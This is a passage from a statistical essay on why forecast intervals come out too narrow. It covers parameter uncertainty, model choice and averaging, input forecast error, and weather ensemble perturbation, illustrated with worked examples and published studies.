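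Both methods should keep each draw's parameters together, because their estimation errors are usually correlated. If a fitted line is too steep, for instance, its intercept is usually too low. For the trend fitted to 25 years of data, parameter uncertainty adds 0.83σ² to the variance 20 years ahead. Drawing the intercept and slope independently would add 1.73σ², about twice as much.

Simulations suggest that drawing the parameters helps but does not always restore full coverage. Cooley and Parke (1987), in *Likelihood and Other Approaches to Prediction in Dynamic Models*, used an autoregression with a true coefficient of 0.9 and estimated it from 200 simulated data sets. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles should contain 80% of outcomes. Five periods ahead, it contained about 71% when they drew only the errors and 76% when they drew the coefficients too. Part of the remaining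 gap comes from bias in the estimated coefficient, which tends to be too low in short samples. The forecasts therefore returned to the mean too quickly, and drawing new coefficients around a low estimate does not correct this.

Cooley and Parke also found that the forecast distribution was not Gaussian, even though every shock was Gaussian. The forecast h periods ahead depends on the coefficient raised to the power h, so overestimating the coefficient moves the forecast further than underestimating it by the same amount. By 20 periods ahead, the distribution was skewed to the right and had much heavier tails than a normal curve. Increasing the variance of Gaussian noise would not reproduce that shape.

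Snyder and colleagues used simulated series with a trend and a seasonal pattern to test their method, which draws the parameters before each path. The table shows average coverage as a percentage of the nominal level, so 100% is ideal.

| Data | Observations | Fixed parameters | Drawn parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 68% | 89% |
| Quarterly | 36 | 83% | 91% |
| Quarterly | 72 | 92% | 95% |
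| Monthly | 36 | 76% | 96% |
| Monthly | 72 | 90% | 95% |

The gain was largest in the shortest samples, as the 1/n term implies. The effect of the horizon was less regular. For quarterly data, coverage with fixed parameters fell from 88% of the nominal level one quarter ahead to 78% at eight quarters. For monthly data, it fell from 82% at one month to 77% at six months, then rose to 88% at 24 months. The models behind these series have changing trends and seasonal patterns, so their errors do not follow the simple drift formula.

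### When parameter uncertainty is too large to ignore

For short horizons, the drift formula supports Chatfield's view that parameter uncertainty is usually minor. With 50 yearly changes, estimating the drift adds 2% to the one-year-ahead forecast variance and 1% to the interval's width.

The formula can also be written as hσ²(1 + h/n), which shows that the relative effect of the drift error depends on the horizon as a fraction of the data's length. An interval that leaves out this error is less than 5% too narrow when h is at most a tenth of n, or two and a half years for 25 years of data. At h = n, it is 29% too narrow. Chatfield says the effect could matter more at long horizons, but only for samples below about 50 observations. For a trending series, it can matter in much larger samples.

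More frequent data do not help much either. Replacing 25 yearly changes with 300 monthly ones multiplies n by 12, but a forecast for 20 years ahead is now 240 steps ahead instead of 20, so h/n is still 0.8. The average change depends only on the first and last values of the series, so the observations between them improve the estimate of σ but not the estimate of the drift.

Chatfield's argument works better for series that return to a fixed mean, because an error in the estimated mean does not grow with the horizon. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 and 50 observations, that error adds about 9% to the width of a long-range forecast interval.

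Even with two centuries of data on stock returns, having to estimate the mean noticeably widens the forecast error. The log return over k years is the sum of k yearly log returns. If those are independent with an unknown mean, the forecast variance is the same as for the random walk with drift. Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, apply this to US returns from 1802 to 2007. For the next 50 years, uncertainty about the mean multiplies the variance by 1 + 50/206, or 1.24, and widens the interval by about 11%. With only the latest 50 years of data, it would double the variance.

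An investor is unsure what the mean stock return is, which adds to the uncertainty about long-run returns. Pastor and Stambaugh make this point about the historical record, in which the variance of 30-year returns, per year, was only 28% of the variance of one-year returns. That figure appears to support what investors have often believed, that stocks are safer over long periods because good years tend to make up for bad ones, but it measures only how much returns varied around their mean.

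Their main model lets the expected return change over time and assumes that investors cannot observe it exactly. The tendency of returns to reverse lowers the long-run variance, while ordinary shocks, uncertainty about the present and future expected return, and uncertainty about the parameters raise it. Together, these effects make the variance per year about 45% higher at 30 years than at one year, and 80% higher at 50. If returns were Gaussian, a 95% interval that scaled the one-year noise by √50 would cover about 86% of 50-year outcomes. Parameter uncertainty explains only part of the increase, and at 30 years its separate contribution is about two-thirds as large as that of ordinary shocks.

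Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion about stocks. *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks* (Carvalho, Lopes and McCulloch, 2015) analyses the same return series with different priors and no additional predictors. It finds that the variance per year falls for roughly the first 30 years and is still below its one-year level at 50 years. Whether the variance rises or falls depends heavily on how persistent changes in the expected return are, and the paper finds little information about this in the data. *When Are Stocks Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (Jondeau, Zhang and Zhu, 2020) also finds lower long-run variance when the expected return on stocks is required to be at least as high as the return on safe assets.

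Both replies include parameter uncertainty. The dispute is about whether reversals in returns outweigh it, and the historical data alone do not settle that. More generally, Koop, Osiewalski and Steel explain in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models* that priors that lead to nearly the same conclusions about the parameters can lead to very different long-run forecasts. For example, an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.95 and a random walk are hard to tell apart in 25 observations, but their error variances fifty periods ahead are about 10σ² and 50σ². A forecaster who uses a Bayesian interval that far ahead should therefore recalculate it with several reasonable priors and report how much the width changes.

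## What does relying on one model leave out?

Even an interval that includes future shocks and parameter uncertainty assumes that the model has the right form. In the random-walk example, that meant a drift that never changes. An assumption like this can fail in three ways:

- The forecaster may choose the wrong form, such as a straight line for a series that grows by a constant percentage.
- The forecaster may try many forms on the same data and keep the one that fits best, which then looks more accurate than it is.
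- The process may change after the forecast origin, so that a model that was right stops being right.

Simulating from the chosen model cannot reveal any of these errors, because every simulated path follows that model. If the model is a straight line plus noise, drawing new parameters gives lines with other slopes but never a curve. The simulation starts after the model has been chosen, so the rejected models have no effect on it. The process also stays the same throughout the simulated future unless the model allows it to change.

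### A good record is not enough

In *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, Clements (2017) returns to an example that Bates and Granger published in 1969. The data are an index of gas, electricity and water output, which rose from 58 in 1948 to 145 in 1965. One model fits a straight line and the other fits exponential growth. Each year's forecast uses only data from earlier years.

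| Typical forecast error (root mean square) | Straight line | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1960 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1961 to 1965 | 6.9 | 1.7 |

At the end of 1960, a forecaster who compared eleven years of genuine forecasts would have chosen the straight line. A 95% interval based on the line's past errors would have extended 2.9 points either side of each forecast, and the next five outcomes were all above their intervals. The errors alone don't show whether the line had always been the wrong form or growth had changed, and Clements allows for both possibilities.

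Copas and Eguchi say that much statistical work tacitly assumes a model with an acceptable fit will give sound inferences. Chatfield gives a counterexample in which two models fitted the same series plausibly, but only one treated it as returning to a mean. The other model's intervals were more realistic and much wider, by far more than parameter uncertainty could explain.

Searching for a model makes good fits even less informative. Draper describes simulations in which Adams applied 114 ways of building a regression to data with no real relationship. The p-value, the probability of getting such a good fit by chance, should have averaged 0.5, but it averaged below 0.01 for every procedure that used a standard method of selecting predictors. *Post-model-selection prediction for GLM's* (2023) cites a related result by Hong and colleagues: when a model is chosen with Akaike's criterion, an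 interval that ignores the choice can have coverage below the nominal level.

Pötscher argued in the published discussion of Draper's paper that searching for a model is legitimate, and that the mistake is calculating the interval as if no search had taken place. One remedy is to repeat the whole search on each bootstrap sample, though Draper noted in 1995 that little was known about how well this worked. *Conditional predictive inference post model selection* (2009) develops intervals that account for model selection and finds that their coverage can be reasonably close to nominal, but neither these intervals nor the bootstrap helps if every candidate model has the wrong form.

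A change in the process can make forecasts as inaccurate as a wrong model form can. Suppose a series varies independently around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean jumped by 2 five years ago. The average of the last 25 years has risen by only 0.4, so forecasts based on it are 1.6 too low on average. A noise-only 95% interval then covers about 64% of outcomes.

Clements describes a correction that adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. In this example, it removes the bias but doubles the variance that the noise alone would give. In the output data, after a separate adjustment for average past errors, it cut the straight line's total squared error from 212 to 121 but raised the exponential model's from 77 to 111. The correction therefore makes forecasts worse unless the model's forecasts are biased. It also can't account for a change that comes after the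 forecast, such as Chatfield's example of the 1973 oil crisis.

### A drift that wanders

The random-walk example can include gradual change if the drift itself moves a little each year:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\eta_t.$$

The drift changes η are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation ω. The forecaster doesn't know about them and still multiplies the average of the last n yearly changes by h. The drift changes add two terms to the forecast variance.

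One term comes from past wandering. The forecast needs the drift as it is now, but the average estimates what it was over the past n years. The most recent drift change affected only one of those n years, so the average misses (n − 1)/n of it. It misses (n − 2)/n of the change before that, and so on. The gap between the current drift and its past average therefore has variance

$$\frac{\omega^2}{n^2}\left[1^2+2^2+\dots+(n-1)^2\right]=\omega^2\,\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}.$$

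The forecast multiplies this gap by h, and so its variance by h².

The other term comes from future wandering. Next year's drift change affects all h yearly changes up to the date being forecast, so it moves the final value by h times its size. The following one counts h − 1 times, and the last counts once. Adding the squares gives a total of

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})=\sigma^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{n}\right)+\underbrace{\omega^2h^2\,\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}}_{\text{past wandering}}+\underbrace{\omega^2\,\frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6}}_{\text{future wandering}}.$$

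The table uses n = 25, σ = 1 and ω = 0.1. The last column is for an interval that includes the error in a constant drift, h²/n, but not the drift's wandering.

| Years ahead | Shocks | Error in constant drift | Past wandering | Future wandering | Total variance | Coverage, noise times √h | Coverage, constant-drift formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 93% | 94% |
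| 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 87% | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 25.7 | 78% | 85% |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 31.4 | 28.7 | 96.1 | 63% | 77% |

Changes in the drift hardly matter one year ahead, but they account for more than 60% of the variance at 20 years. At that horizon, even the intervals from the formula that was exact for a constant drift miss 23% of outcomes.

The forecaster would see almost no sign of the wandering in the residuals. It raises the expected sample variance of the 25 yearly changes by about 4%, but an estimate of that variance from 25 observations has a standard error of about 29%. A forecaster who knew about the wandering could give recent changes more weight. But even with the best weights and an unlimited history, the variance 20 years ahead would be about 87, so most of the extra width is unavoidable.

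The width also depends heavily on ω, which 25 observations barely determine. Halving ω to 0.05 lowers the variance at 20 years from 96 to 51, and doubling it to 0.2 raises the variance to 276.

### Ten forecasts of the price of oil

Draper's best-known example shows how large model error can be. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. They ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios, each a set of assumptions about inputs such as supply, demand and economic growth. They described one scenario, the reference, as a "plausible median case". They concluded in their summary that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise, rather than whether they would.

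The models gave only point forecasts. Under the reference scenario, their forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and the spread among them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper quotes an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion worldwide based on forecasts like these.

Draper then asked what an interval made in 1980 would have looked like if it had included more of the uncertainty. He gave the ten models equal weight and the reference scenario a probability of 32%, with 4% or 8% for each of the others. The forum had not estimated how far prices might stray from a model's forecast even if the model and scenario were right, so Draper assumed a standard deviation equal to 25% of each forecast. He drew 100,000 Gaussian values around the 120 forecasts, in proportion to their weights, and pooled them. The result had a mean of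 about $46 and a standard deviation of about $30. Its variance was

$$895=\underbrace{354}_{\text{scenarios}}+\underbrace{363}_{\text{models}}+\underbrace{178}_{\text{within one model}}.$$

Only 20% of the variance came from uncertainty within a given model and scenario. An interval based on that part alone would have been less than half as wide as one based on the total.

The 20% share depends on the standard deviation Draper assumed. He tried values from 5% to 30% of each forecast, and over that range the share runs from about 1% to 26%. Given his weights, most of the variance therefore lies outside the single model for every value he tried.

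Even the wider distribution's 90% interval, which ran from $20 to $92, missed the actual price of $13, and its 1st percentile was $14. Draper argues that the wider distribution made $13 unlikely but no longer out of the question, so decision makers would have hedged more. However, much of the added width was at high prices, and the actual price was low. One scenario, in which production by the exporters' group OPEC dropped and demand responded little to price, had a probability of 4% and an average forecast of $121, and it accounts for about half the total variance. Draper says that another scenario was "rather like what actually occurred", but the models' average forecast under it was still $29.

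Chatfield's later summary says that the forecasts were for 1990 and that every model's interval missed the outcome. But Draper's paper analyses 1986, and the models had no intervals of their own.

### Averaging over models

Draper's weights for the oil forecasts were judgments. Bayesian model averaging instead calculates the weights from the data. Each candidate model M_k starts with a prior probability, and the data D change it to

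$$w_k=p(M_k\mid D)=\frac{p(M_k)\,p(D\mid M_k)}{\sum_j p(M_j)\,p(D\mid M_j)}.$$

The term p(D | M_k) is the probability of the observed data under the model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. A very flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gains weight only if it fits much better than a simple one. If model k has forecast mean m_k and variance v_k, the combined forecast is m̄ = Σ w_k m_k, with variance

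$$\underbrace{\sum_k w_k v_k}_{\text{within models}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(m_k-\bar m)^2}_{\text{between models}}.$$

To simulate each path, the forecaster picks a model at random according to the weights before drawing its parameters and shocks.

Draper applied this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, but none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper compared six models of how temperature affects the probability of O-ring damage. Five fitted the past flights almost identically, but their average estimates of that probability at 31°F ranged from 54% to 97%. The sixth, which had no temperature effect, received a weight of only 0.5%.

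An earlier analysis with one model put the probability of damage between 50% and 100%, with 90% confidence. Averaging across models widened the range to 33% to 100%, and about 30% of the variance came from differences between models. The conclusion stayed the same, since even a 33% chance of damage was far too high for a launch.

There is some evidence that averaging also improves forecasts. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Madigan reported that in most of the data sets he and his colleagues had analysed, averaging predicted new data better than any single model an analyst might reasonably have chosen.

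### When every model is wrong

*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) explains that Bayesian model averaging is optimal if the candidate models together describe how the data arise and the prior probabilities are correct. Forecasters rarely have such a set of models. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) notes that if all the models are wrong, the weights can still concentrate on a few of them, and averaging then behaves much like choosing one model.

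This happens because evidence accumulates with every observation. Suppose two wrong models start with equal weights, and one gives each observation about 5% more probability than the other. After 25 observations the odds in its favour are about 3.5 to 1, and after 200 they are about 22,000 to 1. By then the between-model variance has almost vanished, even though both models are wrong.

Lavine made a related objection to the Challenger analysis. If many more shuttles had flown in warm weather, the weight would have concentrated on one model and the calculated uncertainty at 31°F would have shrunk towards zero, even though no shuttle had flown in the cold. Draper agreed that the set of candidate models needs to grow as the amount of data grows.

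Stacking, an alternative to Bayesian averaging, chooses the model weights that would have best predicted left-out observations, so it doesn't need to treat any model as true. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) notes that Bayesian averaging can also improve predictions when all the candidates are wrong, because a mixture can resemble processes that no single candidate describes. The main objection it reports is that assigning probabilities to models makes little sense if the forecaster knows they are all false.

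No weighting of the models can account for a possibility that all of them exclude. A model with a prior probability of zero will still have a probability of zero after any amount of data. Draper considers reserving some probability for "other", such as an oil embargo several years before the one in 1973, but asks how much to reserve and which prices to assign it to. He concludes that the problem has no solution.

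### What the spread between models measures

Instead of computing Bayesian weights, many forecasters measure uncertainty by the spread of forecasts from an ensemble, a set of different models. The spread measures only how much the models disagree, so a shared error that shifts every forecast by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

Suppose that m unbiased forecasts have the same error variance v, and that any two errors have correlation ρ. Then

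$$\text{variance between forecasts}=v(1-\rho),\qquad \text{error variance of their average}=v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

With two forecasts, the second expression becomes v(1 + ρ)/2, which Clements gives as the gain from combining two equally accurate forecasts. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.8, the variance between the models is 0.2v, but their average has an error variance of 0.82v. A 95% interval based on the spread would cover about 67% of outcomes. Adding more models of the same kind would barely reduce the error variance, which can't fall below 0.8v.

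Some of the correlation between forecast errors is unavoidable, since the same future shocks affect every forecast. Models that share data, theories or assumptions also share the resulting errors. Granger (1996), in *Can We Improve the Perceived Quality of Economic Forecasts?*, observed that economic forecasters are occasionally all wrong in the same direction, even though they use many techniques. The oil models were also all wrong in the same direction in 1980.

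Even a formal average of models can understate uncertainty when several of them are near-duplicates. Tukey imagined one plausible model with a wide interval alongside several with narrow ones, all with similar point forecasts. If the wide model has a standard deviation of 3 and the others 1, equal weights give a combined standard deviation of 1.7 with three narrow models and 1.3 with twelve. The interval shrinks even though the added models are only versions of the same idea. Tukey would instead have used the widest interval from any model that the data did not rule out. Draper made near-duplicates share the prior probability that one of them would have had. This works if the forecaster can recognise them, which is easier for two versions of one equation than for ten large econometric models.

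### When honest intervals look too wide

Allowing for model error can widen intervals so much that users consider them worthless. Glasbey and Gibson described to Draper a study of the harm from releasing genetically modified micro-organisms, whose predictions would then have been too uncertain to be useful. Draper acknowledged that wider intervals are unpopular, but asked whether that was worse than "missing the truth later".

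Granger proposed reporting 50% intervals instead of 95% ones. They are much narrower and, according to the argument Chatfield reports, better calibrated when there are outliers or the model's assumptions fail. Chatfield replied that an interval with only a 50% chance of containing the outcome seems undesirable, and he preferred 90% or 80% intervals as a compromise.

The calibration argument for 50% intervals is weaker than it looks. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example, a Gaussian 50% interval covers 58% of outcomes, while the 95% interval is almost exactly right. A lower level does not correct a variance that is too small, either. For the wandering drift 20 years ahead, intervals that multiply the noise by √h perform as follows:

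| Nominal level | Actual coverage | Distance either side of the forecast | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 44% | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| 95% | 63% | 8.8 | 19.2 |

The last column also supports Granger's proposal, because a 50% interval with the correct variance is narrower than the misleading 95% interval. A forecaster can therefore give users a fairly narrow range without overstating its probability. Someone guarding against a rare loss still needs a wider range, but the forecaster can report both from the same predictive distribution.

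David Cox objected to combining models into a single distribution. His 1988 report on AIDS in England and Wales had shown the results of 11 models and discussed their strengths and weaknesses in words. He doubted that anyone could justify prior probabilities for the models and feared "bogus quantification". Draper replied that a government with a fixed budget has to weigh the possibilities somehow, and that doing so by intuition may lead to worse decisions. If the forecast was very wide, he suggested, the government could start building facilities that could serve either as AIDS hospitals or for other public purposes, and decide their final use a few years later, when some of the projections would already have proved wrong.

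## What if the inputs must be forecast too?

Averaging over models does not account for errors in inputs that all the models share. Current data may be wrong, as when a statistics office revises its first estimate of national income months later. The models may also need future values of inputs such as income, prices or the weather, which the forecaster has to predict first. A noise-only interval is computed as if both kinds of input were exact.

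### How input error reaches the forecast

Suppose y = bx + e, where x is the input and e is noise with variance σ². To isolate the effect of the input, assume that the forecaster knows b. At the forecast origin there is only a forecast of the input, x̂, so the forecast of y is bx̂ and its error is

$$y-b\hat x=b(x-\hat x)+e.$$

If the input error is unrelated to the noise, the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})=\sigma^2+b^2\operatorname{Var}(x-\hat x).$$

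Suppose b = 2, σ = 1, and the input error has a standard deviation of 0.3√h, as it would if the input were a random walk whose yearly steps had a standard deviation of 0.3. Nominal 95% noise-only intervals then perform as follows.

| Years ahead | Variance from noise | Variance from input error | Total variance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.36 | 91% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 76% |
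| 10 | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 64% |
| 20 | 1 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 51% |

The noise doesn't grow in this example, so constant noise would be right if the future inputs were known. When the inputs must be forecast, their error makes up the larger part of the variance from the third year on.

If the input error and the noise are correlated, the variance gains a third term, 2b Cov(x − x̂, e). In an unexpected recession, for example, incomes fall below their forecast, and households may also become cautious and buy less than usual for that income. The two errors then reinforce each other. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance at five years rises from 2.8 to 4.1 and coverage falls to 66%. With a correlation of −0.5, the errors partly cancel and coverage is 90%. Plotting the residuals against x won't reveal this correlation, because least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with x in the fitting data.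 The forecaster has to compare the residuals with the errors of past input forecasts.

Errors in different inputs can also reinforce each other. If two input errors would each add 1 to the variance alone, together they add 2 when they are independent, but 3.6 when their effects on the forecast have a correlation of 0.8.

Usually b is uncertain as well, so bx is a product of two uncertain quantities. If b has estimate b̂ and variance v, the input forecast has error variance ω², and the two errors are independent, the product has variance

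$$\hat b^2\omega^2+\hat x^2v+v\omega^2.$$

A forecaster who calculates the two effects separately and adds them misses the last term. The product of two Gaussian quantities also isn't Gaussian, so 1.96 standard deviations no longer give exactly 95%. *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models* (Feldstein, 1971) gives formulae for the standard error with uncertain future inputs, for one equation and for a system of equations.

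### Mismeasured present values

Systems Forecasting's *How do you calculate confidence intervals for a prediction?* gives the simplest case. A forecaster measures a quantity that does not change, uses the reading as the forecast, and later compares it with a second reading. The forecast error has variance v₀ + v₁, the sum of the variances of the two measurement errors. If the two variances are equal, a 95% interval that allows only for error in the second reading covers 83% of outcomes.

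Residuals sometimes include this error already. Suppose that in y = 2x + e, with σ = 1, the true input has a standard deviation of 1 and the instrument adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Fitting the model to the noisy readings gives a slope of about 1.6 instead of 2 and a residual variance of about 1.8 instead of 1. For new readings from the same instrument, this slope gives the best linear forecast and the interval has the right coverage. But a model fitted to accurate inputs and then run on noisy ones has a residual variance of 1 and a forecast error variance of 2, so its coverage is 83%. Economists face this problem when they fit a model to revised figures and forecast from first estimates.

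Adding more noise to the output does not always correct for mismeasured inputs. Rahman and Taskin (2026), in *Gaussian Process Prediction under Gaussian Input Error*, study a method that predicts a value from observations at nearby inputs, giving more weight to those more closely correlated with it. Errors in the recorded inputs change those correlations, so treating them as output noise can produce the wrong weights. The paper also extends a result by Cervone and Pillai that input errors can make the predictions more accurate. If correlation falls steeply at short distances and slowly at long ones, an observation's correlation with the value being predicted rises more when its true input is closer than recorded than it falls when its true input is further away. However, the result assumes that the forecaster knows the size of the errors in past inputs and the exact input for the value being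 predicted, so it does not help when that input must itself be forecast, as with next year's prices.

### Tests that use inputs nobody had

An ex ante forecast uses only what the forecaster knew at the forecast origin, while an ex post forecast uses the actual later values of the inputs. The two differ when the inputs include a variable such as income or temperature. The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* points out that they are identical when the inputs are time trends, seasons or public holidays, and its example, a model of beer production, uses only trend and season.

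An ex post test can reasonably show whether a model describes a relationship correctly, but it leaves out the error from forecasting the inputs. In the example with b = 2, a forecaster who tested the model with the actual inputs would find an error variance of 1 and 95% coverage at every horizon. With forecast inputs, coverage five years ahead would be 76%. Switching to percentiles of the test errors, quantile regression or conformal calibration wouldn't help, because these methods would be fitted to errors that contain no input error and would reproduce the variance of 1. Their intervals would be too narrow for ex ante forecasts unless the input errors happened to offset the noise.

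Tashman (2018) argues in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models* that the intervals normally reported with regressions assume forecasters know or can control the future inputs. When they can't do either, the intervals are "erroneously narrow". The assumption may hold for a shop's own prices, which it controls, but not for its competitors' prices.

Ashley asked in 1983 whether a badly forecast input is worth including at all. The core of his answer follows from the variance formula. Leaving x out and using its average adds b²Var(x) to the squared error, while using a forecast of x adds b² times that forecast's mean squared error. If the forecast's mean squared error exceeds the variance of x, the model does at least as well without x. Even when it is below the variance, including x may still make the forecasts worse. Allen (1984), in *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric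 Models*, reports Ashley's rule of thumb that the benefit of including x is doubtful once the ratio of mean squared error to variance exceeds about 0.7.

Allen's example uses cranberry yields in Massachusetts from 1932 to 1979. A growers' cooperative needed to forecast yields before leasing storage bins. The basic model used a time trend and indicators for sprinkler irrigation and wet harvesting. Allen then added winter temperatures, first the actual values and then forecasts from a simple time-series model. The table gives the mean squared error in yield, in squared barrels per acre.

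| Temperatures added | Actual values | Forecast values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| December | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| February | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 62.1 |

The model with both months is the best of the four when judged with actual temperatures, but the worst with forecast temperatures. The ratios for the temperature forecasts were 0.94 for December and 0.91 for February, so these forecasts passed Ashley's test but failed the stricter rule of thumb. July's ratio was 1.07, so it failed both.

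These figures also allow a rough check of the variance formula. A slightly larger version of Allen's model has coefficients of 0.92 for February and 0.34 for December. Multiplying the square of each coefficient by the squared error of that month's temperature forecast, then adding both products to 48.9, gives 63.8, close to the 62.1 that Allen found. A 95% interval based on the errors with actual temperatures would cover about 92% of Gaussian outcomes if it were used with forecast temperatures. The drop in coverage is modest because temperature explains only a small part of the yield.

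Chatfield cites later work by Ashley to explain why, "contrary to many people's intuition", models with explanatory variables need not forecast better than models that use only a series' own past. In Allen's data, though, the time-series model had a mean squared error of 97, far above that of the regression with forecast temperatures. But the ratio is estimated from past forecasts and may be unreliable when there are few of them. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (Lin, Chou and Chou, 2011) therefore developed formal tests of Ashley's criterion and applied them to six series from a survey of professional economic forecasters.

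At long horizons, many inputs reach Ashley's limit even with the best possible forecast. For a driver that returns to a fixed mean, the best forecast many years ahead is close to that mean, so the ratio approaches 1. Knowing how the driver affects y then barely improves the point forecast, but the interval should still include the driver's whole variance, multiplied by b².

The direct remedy is to save the input forecasts made at each past origin, rerun the model with them, and measure the errors. One of Allen's reviewers suggested also estimating the coefficients from forecast inputs. That would shrink the coefficients of badly forecast inputs, as happened with the noisy instrument above, and the residuals would include the input error. Allen also quotes two economists who thought that intervals allowing for input error were hard to compute and usually too wide for decisions. He replied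 that the mean squared error is easy to compute, and that decision makers would surely prefer a forecast with a wide interval to none.

### Perturbing the inputs and rerunning the model

A forecaster can draw many possible sets of inputs, run the model on each, add a separate draw of output noise to each result and take percentiles of the totals. The input draws should reflect the size of past input errors at that horizon and the correlations between those errors. The output noise is still needed because the model would make errors even with perfect inputs.

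For a straight-line model with known coefficients this gives the same answer as the formula. It gives a different one when the effect of an input depends on its level. Suppose electricity demand is 100 on cool days and rises by 5 for each degree above 20°C, when people turn on air conditioning, and temperature forecasts have a standard error of 2 degrees. Leaving output noise aside:

- With a forecast of 10°C, the temperature error has practically no effect on demand.
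- At 18°C the point forecast is still 100, but there is a 16% chance that the temperature passes 20°C and a 2.5% chance that demand exceeds 109.6. Mean demand is 100.8.
- At 24°C the point forecast is 120, and the central 95% of runs lie between about 100 and 140.

Gaussian noise of constant size around the point forecast can't reproduce all three distributions. It is too wide on the cool day, too narrow on the hot one, and misses the long upper tail on the mild one. Rerunning the model also keeps related outputs consistent. If a simulated heatwave lasts three days and covers two cities, demand rises in both cities on all three days. This matters to a grid operator, who has to meet the total demand.

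Xie, Chen and Weng (2019), in *Input Modeling and Uncertainty Quantification for Improving Volatile Residential Load Forecasting*, found that most methods of forecasting electricity use treat the predicted inputs as if they were free of error. Some filter noise out of the inputs, which may improve the point forecast but leaves the interval unchanged. Xie and colleagues first predict each input together with its uncertainty, then pass both to a second model. They approximate that model by a straight line near the predicted inputs, so the variance becomes

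$$\sigma^2+g^{\top}\Sigma g,$$

where g holds the model's sensitivity to each input and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the input errors. In tests on four standard power networks with between 8 and 123 connection points, this gave better point forecasts and better interval coverage than the competing methods. It needs far fewer calculations than rerunning the model thousands of times, but a straight line fails near a bend. In the air-conditioning example the sensitivity at 18°C is zero, so the formula would add nothing to the variance.

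### What weather ensembles add, and what they miss

Weather forecasters perturb inputs because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in estimating its initial state grow exponentially. If an error of 0.1 degrees doubled every two days, it would reach 3.2 degrees after ten days, while the √h rule would give 0.3 degrees. The growth also varies with the weather, so forecasters can use an ensemble to see which days are harder to forecast.

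The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its physical model 50 times from slightly different initial states. Some differences come from repeating the estimate of the current weather with altered observations, and others are patterns chosen because they make the forecasts diverge quickly. The centre also makes random changes to the model's physics to represent model error (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, 2026). *Forecast combinations* (2022) contrasts this approach with most statistical methods, which include random noise but usually ignore uncertainty about initial conditions.

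Changing only the inputs would leave out model error, including any bias that all the runs share. A wrong model can also respond too weakly to its inputs. Suppose the true b is 2 but the model uses 1, and the input forecast is zero, so the wrong slope causes no bias. At five years, perturbing the input and adding the correct noise would give a variance of 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 instead of 2.8. Coverage would be 84%, even though the forecaster had described the input error perfectly.

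For weather models that learn from past data, Adamov and colleagues say that perturbing the inputs takes little computation but is "spread-limited", because a neural network that produces a single forecast tends to turn nearby inputs into almost identical outputs.

Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, compared input perturbation with statistical correction of the output. They used Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on weather data from 1979 to 2017, to forecast wind, temperature and pressure patterns over Europe up to about eight days ahead. They perturbed its initial state in three ways:

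- They added independent Gaussian noise at every point on the map.
- They added a scaled difference between the weather on two past dates, taken from the same month in different years. Unlike independent noise, this preserves physical relationships between places and variables.
- They started the network from the ECMWF ensemble's own initial states.

The statistical corrections turned a single forecast into a distribution without changing the inputs. Bülte and colleagues fitted them to forecasts and outcomes from 2018 to 2021 and tested every method on 2022. One correction assumed only that a higher forecast implies a higher range of outcomes. The other used a neural network to estimate the distribution's parameters. With these corrections, Pangu-Weather improved on the ECMWF ensemble for forecasts up to five days ahead.

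Bülte and colleagues stress that the perturbed inputs account only for uncertainty about the initial state. The corrections are fitted to the total error of past forecasts, so they also include model error and can remove a persistent bias. But because each correction is fitted separately for one place and horizon, the corrections don't capture how errors are correlated across places and horizons, as reruns of the model do. The researchers also excluded a method that starts runs from several dates around the forecast origin. Some of those dates lie in the future, so the method can be tested on past data but can't be used to make real forecasts.

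The forecaster also has to choose the size of the perturbation. Bülte and colleagues got better results with Gaussian noise of 0.001 standard deviations than with the 0.3 that an earlier study had used for another network. Such tuning can improve the forecasts, but it doesn't measure the error in the initial state. Systems Forecasting objects similarly to perturbing a model's parameters: "we can get whatever answer we want by choosing the range."

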